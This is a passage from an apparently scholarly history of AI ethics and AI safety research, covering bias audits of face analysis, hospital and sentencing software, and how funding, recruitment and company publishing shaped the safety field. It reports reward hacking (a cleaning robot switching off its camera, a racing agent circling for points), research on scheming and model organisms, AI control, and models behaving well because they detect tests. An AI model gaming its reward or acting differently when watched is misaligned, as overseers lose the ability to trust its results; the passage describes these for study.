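| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The overall figure is an average in which each group counts according to its share of the photographs. For Microsoft, with the groups in the same order as in the table, it is

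0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3.

In the government test set, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women. With that set's mix of people, the same error rates would give

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 = 2.2.

An error rate of 2.2 per cent would have given an engineer little reason to worry, even though the software misjudged one in five darker-skinned women.

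The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the result. But Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were of consistent quality, and found much the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, studied software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

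However, Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. When the researchers simulated a selection without this gap, the proportion of automatically qualified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

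### Why outsiders found these failures

The companies had better access to their own systems than any outsider, so they did not miss the failures or leave them alone for lack of data. Northpointe had even compared races in its own study, which found that COMPAS ranked defendants by risk almost equally well for both, at 69 per cent for white defendants and 67 per cent for Black defendants, on a measure where guessing would give 50. But this measure combines two kinds of mistake, rating a harmless person as dangerous and rating a dangerous person as harmless. ProPublica found the difference between races by counting these mistakes separately.

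The health-care software had also passed the usual test. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used programs of this type by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outside researchers rarely get: a hospital's record of the software's inputs and scores, together with the same patients' diagnoses and blood tests. They were mostly medical researchers, and they asked whether patients with equal scores were equally ill.

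Buolamwini had a personal reason to look for skin-type bias. In *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*, she recounts that a robot she programmed as a student could not detect her face, and she had to use her white roommate's to finish the assignment. At MIT she resorted to wearing a white mask. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* adds that her team once built an art installation that followed people's head movements, and needed a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it in public. An engineer whose face the software always detected would not have had these experiences. The test needed no inside access, because all three companies let the public try their software.

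Others had noticed similar problems earlier. CNN reported in 2009 that Hewlett-Packard was investigating a claim that its webcams could not detect Black people. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre, who worked for the Salvation Army's prison services, studied how a different risk score rated 532 men and found that it wrongly rated 42.7 per cent of the Black men as high risk, against 27.7 per cent of the white men. Whiteacre urged prisons to run the same simple check on their own scores, and ProPublica used it in 2016.

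Eric Holder, as US Attorney General, had also asked the US Sentencing Commission to study bias in such scores, but the commission told ProPublica it was not conducting such a study. This is a clear case of undone science, since a senior official had asked for the research and explained its purpose.

### Cleaning robots and a racing boat

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, a month after ProPublica's investigation. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. The six wanted to turn worries about advanced AI into experiments that ordinary machine-learning researchers could run, and they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative.

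Their subject was accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from designing a system badly, a definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, quote. They described five problems, mostly with the example of a robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the shortest path goes through it.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
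- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

All five apply naturally to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Researchers had recently used this method to master Atari games and Go, so people at Google and OpenAI had many such agents to watch.

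In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, also of OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

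As an invented example, suppose the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, so a boat that hits them all and finishes in two minutes gets 300 points. If three targets in the lagoon reappear every ten seconds, a boat that stays there and keeps hitting them gets 3 × 10 × 12 = 360 points in the same two minutes, so the agent has no reason to finish.

Philosophers had described this failure for years, and Wiener's war game had the same structure, but reinforcement learning made it easy to see. The designer has to express the goal as a number, and the agent makes so many attempts to raise that number that it is likely to find any easier way to do it. Anyone watching can tell that a burning boat going in circles is not winning a race, and researchers can repeat the experiment cheaply without hurting anyone.

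### The 2016 agenda and real deployments

The boat and the health-care software have essentially the same fault. Each system did well on a number chosen to stand for something else: game points for racing, and medical bills for illness. The health-care software did not search for loopholes as the boat agent did, but it is still a good example of an AI accident as *Concrete Problems* defines the term.

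Nobody could see the hospital's failure on a screen, though. Good cost predictions looked like success to anyone who did not know that some patients get less treatment than others for the same disease. To recognise the mistake, a researcher needed knowledge of American health care, which expertise in reinforcement learning would not have supplied. *Concrete Problems* did mention fairness, privacy and other social effects, but as related work by other people.

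*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper by the AI auditor Inioluwa Deborah Raji and the engineer Roel Dobbe, compared the agenda with real incidents. Raji and Dobbe found that its vocabulary describes many of the failures that happen in practice. But they argued that the agenda treats an accident as a departure from the designer's intent, and so leaves out much of what determines whether a system is safe in use. They proposed a "socio-technical" view, which includes the organisations and people around the software as well as the software.

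COMPAS shows why checking a system against its designer's intention is not always enough. Northpointe wanted scores that meant the same thing for each race, and largely got them. A defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong high score still has reason to object to what Northpointe chose to equalise. "Distributional shift" describes the face-analysis failure fairly well if the companies trained their software mainly on lighter faces, but it doesn't explain why three companies sold the software without anyone publishing a test on darker faces.

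Acting on the critique would make experiments harder. A researcher can change the boat's reward and run the game again in an afternoon, but can't easily rerun a county's court system. *Concrete Problems* was influential partly because it left out so much that is hard to test.

### Two complaints and their replies

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a long-standing complaint on each side. One, the "distraction argument", is that worry about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups. Gebru has made this argument prominently. On this view, focusing on extinction postpones work on injustice until a speculative problem is solved.

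The argument works only if the two causes compete for the same limited resources, and public concern doesn't seem to be limited in that way. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

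The complaint that AI safety research takes money from research on discrimination is more convincing about public bodies than about private donors. Many effective altruist donors who paid for safety research would probably not have given the same sums to work on discrimination, so their grants may have displaced little funding. But a government that gives one AI institute a fixed budget has to choose between the two kinds of research.

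In the other direction, the "scoping argument" is that AI ethics researchers give engineers too little to act on. An engineer who hears that a system should be just or inclusive may not know what to change in the model or its training. This is sometimes true, but it doesn't describe the founding studies of AI ethics well. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, trained a program to predict chronic illness instead of cost, which raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The program became only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients, with that group accounting for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent.

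*Gender Shades* also led to changes. IBM's chief architect for its Watson AI system told MIT News that the company had a new model, trained on a more balanced set of half a million images, although he said it was not specifically a response to the paper. Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at all three. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the original study had covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. The comparison suggests that the improvement came from public criticism and not just general technical progress.

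Some recommendations from AI ethics require action by legislators or judges rather than engineers. If a court should not use a risk score, for example, a better model won't help. Safety researchers also use vague terms, since "human values" is no easier to program than "justice".

### Measuring the distance between the communities

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often the two communities work together. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers: 2,874 with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords, and 609 with both. The safety and ethics counts are almost equal, so neither community had displaced the other at these conferences. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together,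 leaving out people with only one paper.

Their main measure, homophily, is the share of links that join two people from the same community. Imagine three safety researchers, Ann, Ben and Cat, who have all written papers with one another, and three ethics researchers, Xan, Yan and Zoe, who have done the same. Cat and Xan have also written a paper together. Six of the seven links stay within a community, so homophily is 6/7, or 86 per cent. For the safety researchers alone it is 3/4, because four links involve them and one of those goes to Xan.

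In the real network, homophily was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that overall homophily would have been about 51 per cent if authors had paid no attention to community, so the separation is real. But just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had keywords from both lists. The three percentages are consistent with each other if every link joins people counted as purely safety or purely ethics. The homophily calculation therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign them to one side, and both choices hide many of the authors who had keywords from both lists.

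The second finding is that a small share of researchers links most of the two communities. In the imaginary network, every chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher passes through Cat and Xan. If Cat leaves, Ann and Ben have no connection to the other side. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections. In their detailed results, which are about authors rather than papers, the best-connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between the communities.

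A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so the apparent fragility of this one is not unusual. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The divide between safety and ethics therefore explains almost none of the concentration.

Distances in the network also show a smaller divide than the headline figure. Five steps or fewer connect 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each community, and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of a randomly chosen colleague in ethics, which suggests that AI ethics is a loose collection of small groups.

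The study starts in 2020, so it can't show when the communities separated. It also doesn't show that the separation is unusual, because two branches of machine learning with no dispute between them might have similar scores.

### Joining the communities through shared problems

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to remove the boundary by defining AI safety more broadly. They argue that it should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe, and that each project should compete on its merits. This would let researchers who study discrimination join policy discussions about safety. But it would not settle how a funder should compare a biased hiring program with a small chance of disaster, and much of the disagreement is about that comparison.

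In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) look for problems that both communities already study. They distinguish four ways of handling the tension between the two: attacking the other side, ignoring it, sharing conferences while talking past each other, and "critical bridging", which means stating disagreements openly and working together where possible. They compare 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and institutes. One of the two researchers labelled each paper by the risks and remedies in its title and abstract.

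Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and safety researchers share concerns about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, changes in data and malicious use. But the two communities often want different things from the same work. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations of a model's decisions so that people can hold someone responsible after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. A method that meets one need may not meet the other. The language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all recent papers sound alike.

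They deliberately left out funding, moral philosophy and the social life of the two communities, though they acknowledge these may be the main causes of the hostility. They also concede that confrontation is sometimes useful, because a company can use a compromise to justify doing very little.

Differences in method may be harder to overcome than differences in topic. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents from all backgrounds saw studies of people who use AI, or who live with its effects, as valuable evidence, but technical researchers valued them less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Some technical researchers criticised their own field's habit of reducing a complicated harm to a single score. Most respondents came through a conference meant to bring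 safety and ethics together, so researchers who avoid such events may be even less willing to work across disciplines.

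## 2015 to 2026: how recruitment and funding steered AI safety research

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. Public interest in AI drew some of them in, but the charity credits much of the growth to active recruiting and training. In a field this small, recruiters and the few donors who pay for their work can have a large effect on which failures people study.

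### How newcomers learn which failures matter

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies how ideas about AI spread through institutions, began examining this process in 2022. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had often met the same tight-knit group at AI events. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what would happen once the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave people like them large sums.

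In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They did not study other communities in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more close-knit than AI ethics or any other young field.

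The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in October 2018. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, its founders' first priority was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that even people who work on alignment for a living must win the trust of existing members to join, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. Anyone who wants to join therefore has a reason to write about failures that the members already take seriously.

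Career advisers also argue for recruiting itself. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a "multiplier" by which someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to spend a whole career in the field almost doubles their own lifetime impact. The essay rightly calls this the naive case, since the friend could apply the same reasoning and recruit instead of doing research. According to a 2024 report on a 2022 alignment course, listed in LessWrong's *AI alignment fieldbuilding*, the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5 to 37 per cent. Many participants presumably hoped to change jobs anyway, so the course can't be credited with the whole rise.

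Members of the community ask one another when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. They share these questions more than they share answers, and the habit of asking has spread. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, asked each person in the room for their probability of doom. Anyone who answers, even with a very low number, has accepted catastrophe as the subject. Such questions are a poor fit for Weizenbaum's worry about officials who hide behind software, which has no obvious date or probability to forecast.

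Research papers make a failure easier to study because later students can reuse their definitions and code. A donor can also influence a paper without its author noticing. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, paid for some computer science professors to spend a term on research instead of teaching, and that the professors thought of the money as just another grant. She and some colleagues also found forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Ahmed would like the kind of disclosure readers expect when a tobacco company pays for research.

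Prize competitions can in principle work against conformity. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI, and said that a serious mistake in those views would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest private donor, held a similar contest, which drew 135 entries and offered prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 (Schukraft 2023). Few donors fund criticism of their own views, but the contest asked when AI would transform the world and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. An entrant could argue for a much lower probability, but an essay on why biased hiring software matters more would have been off topic.

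### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists rank causes by the good they expect from an extra unit of money or work. Their usual method considers a problem's scale, its tractability and its neglectedness. In a simple version that counts only deaths,

deaths prevented by an extra $1 million = *S* × *T* × *N*

*S*, the scale, is the number of deaths expected if nothing changes. *T*, the tractability, is the share of those deaths that doubling current spending would prevent. *N*, the neglectedness, is $1 million divided by current spending, so it is large when current spending is small. The formula assumes that each added dollar, up to the doubling, prevents the same number of deaths.

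All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose faulty medical software is certain to kill 100,000 people, the world spends $100 million on the problem, and doubling that would prevent a tenth of the deaths. An extra $1 million then prevents

100,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 100 deaths.

Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The world spends $100 million on this problem too, but it is much harder, and doubling the spending would remove only a hundredth of the risk. An extra $1 million prevents, on average,

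(0.01 × 8,000,000,000) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,000 deaths.

The extinction risk comes out 80 times ahead, although it will probably never happen and research does little to reduce it. Other inputs give very different results:

| Change to the extinction case | Expected deaths prevented per extra $1 million |
|---|---|
| No change | 8,000 |
| 5 per cent chance of extinction | 40,000 |
| Spending already 30 times higher | 267 |
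| 0.1 per cent chance, and doubling removes 0.1 per cent of the risk | 80 |
| 8 trillion future lives counted as well | about 8 million |

The extinction risk still ranks first if one estimate is ten times too high, but a second such error brings its result down to 80, below the 100 for medical software. Counting future people raises even that pessimistic result to about 80,000, more than almost any present harm would score. Holly Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI development, has suggested that people developed longtermism largely so that AI safety would rank first in this kind of calculation. In this example, though, the extinction risk ranks first on the original estimates even without counting future people.

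EA Forum's *AI safety* cites a survey of about 700 machine-learning researchers to answer the common objection that any cause can come first if its advocates imagine a large enough disaster and attach a tiny probability to it. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI turns out extremely badly was 5 per cent. This fairly answers the point about tiny probabilities, although "extremely badly" covers more than extinction. But the survey doesn't help estimate *T*, the share of the risk that research could remove, and an error in *T* matters exactly as much as an error in the probability.

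Donors who consider neglectedness rank a cause lower when other people are already working on it. Such a donor can agree that discrimination by software is serious and still leave it to others. The same rule should make AI safety less attractive as the field grows. Its staff grew roughly thirtyfold between 2017 and 2025, and if spending grew as much, an extra dollar would buy a thirtieth of what it did in 2017.

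### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy, which directs much of the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $1.2 million for technical AI safety in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 total was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Without it, the total would have doubled instead of rising more than sixfold. Annual giving peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and had fallen to about $46 million in 2023.

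The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". That category is broader than technical safety, so the figure doesn't show that technical grants recovered.

Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund made named grants totaling $18.7 million for AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The grants stopped for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research, and some recipients had to give money back. The collapse also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had often supported the same groups. For example, Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million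 from FTX in 2022.

Grants for AI governance, meaning research on policy and institutions, came to only $0.4 million in 2018. By 2021 they had reached $3.6 million. They nearly tripled the next year, to $10.3 million, and stood at $18.4 million in 2023. This is a 46-fold increase in five years, and much of it came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. However, in 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, more than the grants from those four years combined. Because that grant was so large, the growth rate depends heavily on which year an analyst starts from.

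In 2023, governments began funding AI safety research on a scale similar to that of private donors. Public records up to mid-2026 show about $764 million in individual grants and programmes, including roughly $415 million from private donors and $339 million from governments. Britain's AI institute and its forerunner account for $159 million of the government share. Some of the government money is budget that officials have announced but may not have spent yet, so the two totals are only roughly comparable.

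Investors, who unlike donors want a return, have also put about $268 million into start-ups. About four-fifths of that went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, which sell protection against attacks on AI systems. A bank will pay to stop an intruder from hijacking its chatbot, but it has less reason to pay for research on failures that hurt people who are not its customers.

Counts of events need more caution than sums of money, because they depend partly on how the data was collected. Records of the field show 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. Some of this apparent boom is due to the collection method, because the recent entries come from a detailed search of original documents, while many of the earlier ones come from retrospectives that mention only the best-known groups.

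### Whether research topics follow the money

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, grants did not increase before papers did, as they should have if donors had chosen the topics. Grants specifically for it total only about $1 million, while papers that use its usual terms rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That is about 37 times the field's average number of papers per dollar. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that interpretability was the largest topic, at 34.9 per cent.

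But lists of grants don't include salaries, and AI companies employed many of the leading interpretability researchers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the enthusiasm for interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers associated with them. Transformer, which reports this, also quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why academics joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Money may therefore have drawn researchers to the field through company salaries. Interpretability was probably also attractive because a student can analyze a small open model with little funding.

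By contrast, work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, declined from about 2020. MIRI had turned to the topic in 2013, and grants had outpaced the number of papers. In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communication and policy. By then the most capable systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text, which looked little like an agent with one fixed score. Donors became less willing to pay for theory that ignored how such models work. The rival explanation fits this case well, because the technology changed and people who had long pictured AI as such an agent mostly moved on.

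Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, the year Redwood opened. Redwood's best-known line of work, AI control, took shape as a research agenda only in 2023. It looks for ways to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. In effect, Open Philanthropy had funded a group of people who later settled on a problem. A donor who works this way steers research mainly by choosing researchers, and that influence won't show up in grant records sorted by topic.

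### The argument over insularity

A donor's preferences among researchers matter more in a field where most people know each other. Transformer cites METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, as an example. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from effective altruist funding and recruiting organisations. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was assembling a new team, told Transformer that hiring an acquaintance is far easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. This does save effort, but it also tends to produce groups whose members worry about the same things.

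Such a group may also fail to check its own results carefully enough. Transformer quotes researchers who fear this is happening in work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. A small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers, and they already expect dangerous AI soon. The critics compare them to scientists who, 50 years ago, wanted apes to learn language and overestimated how much the apes had learned. The critics want better experiments because they take scheming seriously.

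Those who defend the field's insularity point first to how universities treated the subject. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. American federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Researchers who needed a professor's approval or a government grant would have found it hard to start, and the dangers that concerned them would have gone unstudied for longer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

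Critics of AI safety have also built a separate venue, because mainstream computer science seems to have been unwelcoming to them as well as to people who feared runaway AI. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who collected papers about power that had struggled to get published. They told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative about the computing community. The contributors then reviewed one another's work.

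By one measure, AI safety researchers are no longer cut off from other computer scientists. *Whose Safety?* found 97.1 per cent of its safety papers at conferences on machine learning and language processing, and only 63 papers at the three ethics conferences it covered. It did not count forum posts, where much of the more speculative work appears. Safety researchers are still separated mainly from people who study AI's effects on society. Bo and colleagues note that AI safety has responded to criticism by including more work on governance and whole systems, so this gap may be closing too.

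Insularity does not seem to have given AI safety experts one shared view of the danger. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research non-profit FAR.AI published in 2024, reports 17 private interviews with experts in the field. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some put more weight on extreme inequality, failing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, and eight called it too insular. Two of the eight said that colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics.

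Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the early theoretical work. He said theory was the best anyone could do when there were no highly capable general models to experiment on, but that experiments had since become the better choice.

Five of the experts interviewed thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, though worries about safety had helped to inspire all three. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, said that something would seem wrong if the three biggest oil companies had been founded by people worried about climate change.

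Simple groupthink is unlikely to produce so much open disagreement. But the interviewer deliberately looked for a range of opinions, which would make the field seem more divided than it is, and nobody from MIRI was available. Everyone the interviewer approached also took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so although they disagreed about how a catastrophe might happen, they already accepted that catastrophe was the right thing to study.

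### A proposed code for safety research

Researchers who share assumptions can still agree on rules for catching one another's mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish their failures, and name their funders and conflicts of interest, which would answer Ahmed's complaint about disclosure. They would also have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result behind any major safety claim.

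Navaie asks more of AI safety research than of ordinary machine learning because its claims are harder to support. An engineer can show that a model translates Welsh by having it do so. But no finite set of tests can prove a safety researcher's claim that a model will never help make a weapon. The model might even behave well during tests because it can detect them.

In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for zero out of ten extends to 27.8 per cent, so citing such checks could be uncommon rather than absent. Navaie was also the only person to code the papers. Ordinary machine-learning papers seldom get independent replications either, so the pilot doesn't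 show that insularity caused the lack of outside checks.

The code would be expensive to follow, since a hostile replication needs staff and computing power. It also needs access to the model, which a company may refuse. Navaie allows researchers to withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details if they list what they withhold and explain why. Most of the principles concern how well a paper supports its claim, so a team could follow them and still study the same failure as their colleagues. The last principle calls for devil's advocates and for audits by people from other disciplines, who might ask why the team chose that failure.

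## 2020 to 2026: what companies and conferences publish, and what they leave out

Published papers are more direct evidence of what researchers studied than grants, which show what donors hoped they would study. Between 2024 and 2026, four teams counted papers or lists of risks to see which AI failures get attention. They used different samples and definitions, but all four found gaps in the coverage of failures that arise when AI systems interact with people, or with one another, in everyday use.

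### What the leading companies publish

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and kept papers on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They assigned each of the 80 remaining papers to the category that fitted it best.

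Four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, with 31, is about making better use of people's feedback when training a model. Another 19 papers are on interpretability, 10 on robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) and 9 on tests for dangerous properties. Only one paper is about "model organisms", simple models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result.

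Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control or on multi-agent safety, the study of failures that arise when AI systems interact. An early example of such a failure is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped to briefly erase about a trillion dollars in stock market value.

Delaney and colleagues judged whether the gaps would last by asking if each kind of research could improve a company's reputation, ease its dealings with regulators or make its product more useful. Work on human feedback does all three, since it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers or produce illegal content, and much more helpful. Multi-agent safety does little for a company's reputation or its dealings with regulators. When several companies' systems fail together, it is hard to assign blame, so no single company's reputation suffers and regulators struggle to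 write a rule.

Building model organisms may harm the company that does it. Showing how a model can learn to deceive may alarm the public and attract new regulation. If the company's product later causes harm, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew of the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and fundamentally safer designs to stay slow unless governments, donors or universities supported it.

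Delaney and colleagues deliberately leave the beliefs of the companies' staff out of their analysis, but those beliefs may matter in at least one category. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest, much as Dan Hendrycks has, that this may reflect the company's own values more than general corporate incentives.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety is misleading. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interacting agents, and its researchers had helped create Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate. The search missed such work because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website did not link to it, or the title contained none of the expected safety terms. DeepMind's team also did not describe its work as safety research. Part of the gap therefore came from how people labeled the work, and a safety researcher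 searching for the usual terms might have missed it too.

### Failures that appear after release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included research on systems that companies had already released, which Delaney and colleagues left out. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They then used keyword searches and language models to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. For most of the results, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

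Safety and reliability papers made up 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. The companies' choice of topics also has more influence, because their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

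Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words about high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They found 67 company papers (4 per cent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 per cent of the universities'). They conclude that companies severely neglect these areas.

A difference of two percentage points is weak evidence against companies in particular, and the keywords are crude. Fewer than a fifth of the finance papers, for example, were about safety at all. The breakdown by topic is more informative:

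| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |

The companies published almost as many papers as the universities on factual and coding errors, despite having less than half the total output, but fewer than a sixth as many on misinformation. A plausible reason is that wrong answers annoy paying customers, whereas misinformation mostly hurts other people. Delaney and colleagues described the same incentive to make products useful.

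None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot. By then Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them.

Even research on testing mostly covers the period before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers and estimated that only 15 to 35 per cent deal substantially with problems after release. The range is wide because both models left many papers unclassified. The share was similar for companies and universities, so commercial motives alone can't explain it.

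Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies have changed what they mean by bias. In the statistical sense, a lender's model is biased if it wrongly turns down more applicants from one group than from another, which researchers can detect by comparing many decisions. Companies, they argue, increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, which the developer shapes before release. But a model might express admirable views on equality and still misjudge loan applications. Strauss and colleagues infer this shift from a handful of examples, such as Anthropic's research on the values its Claude models express, and have not measured it.

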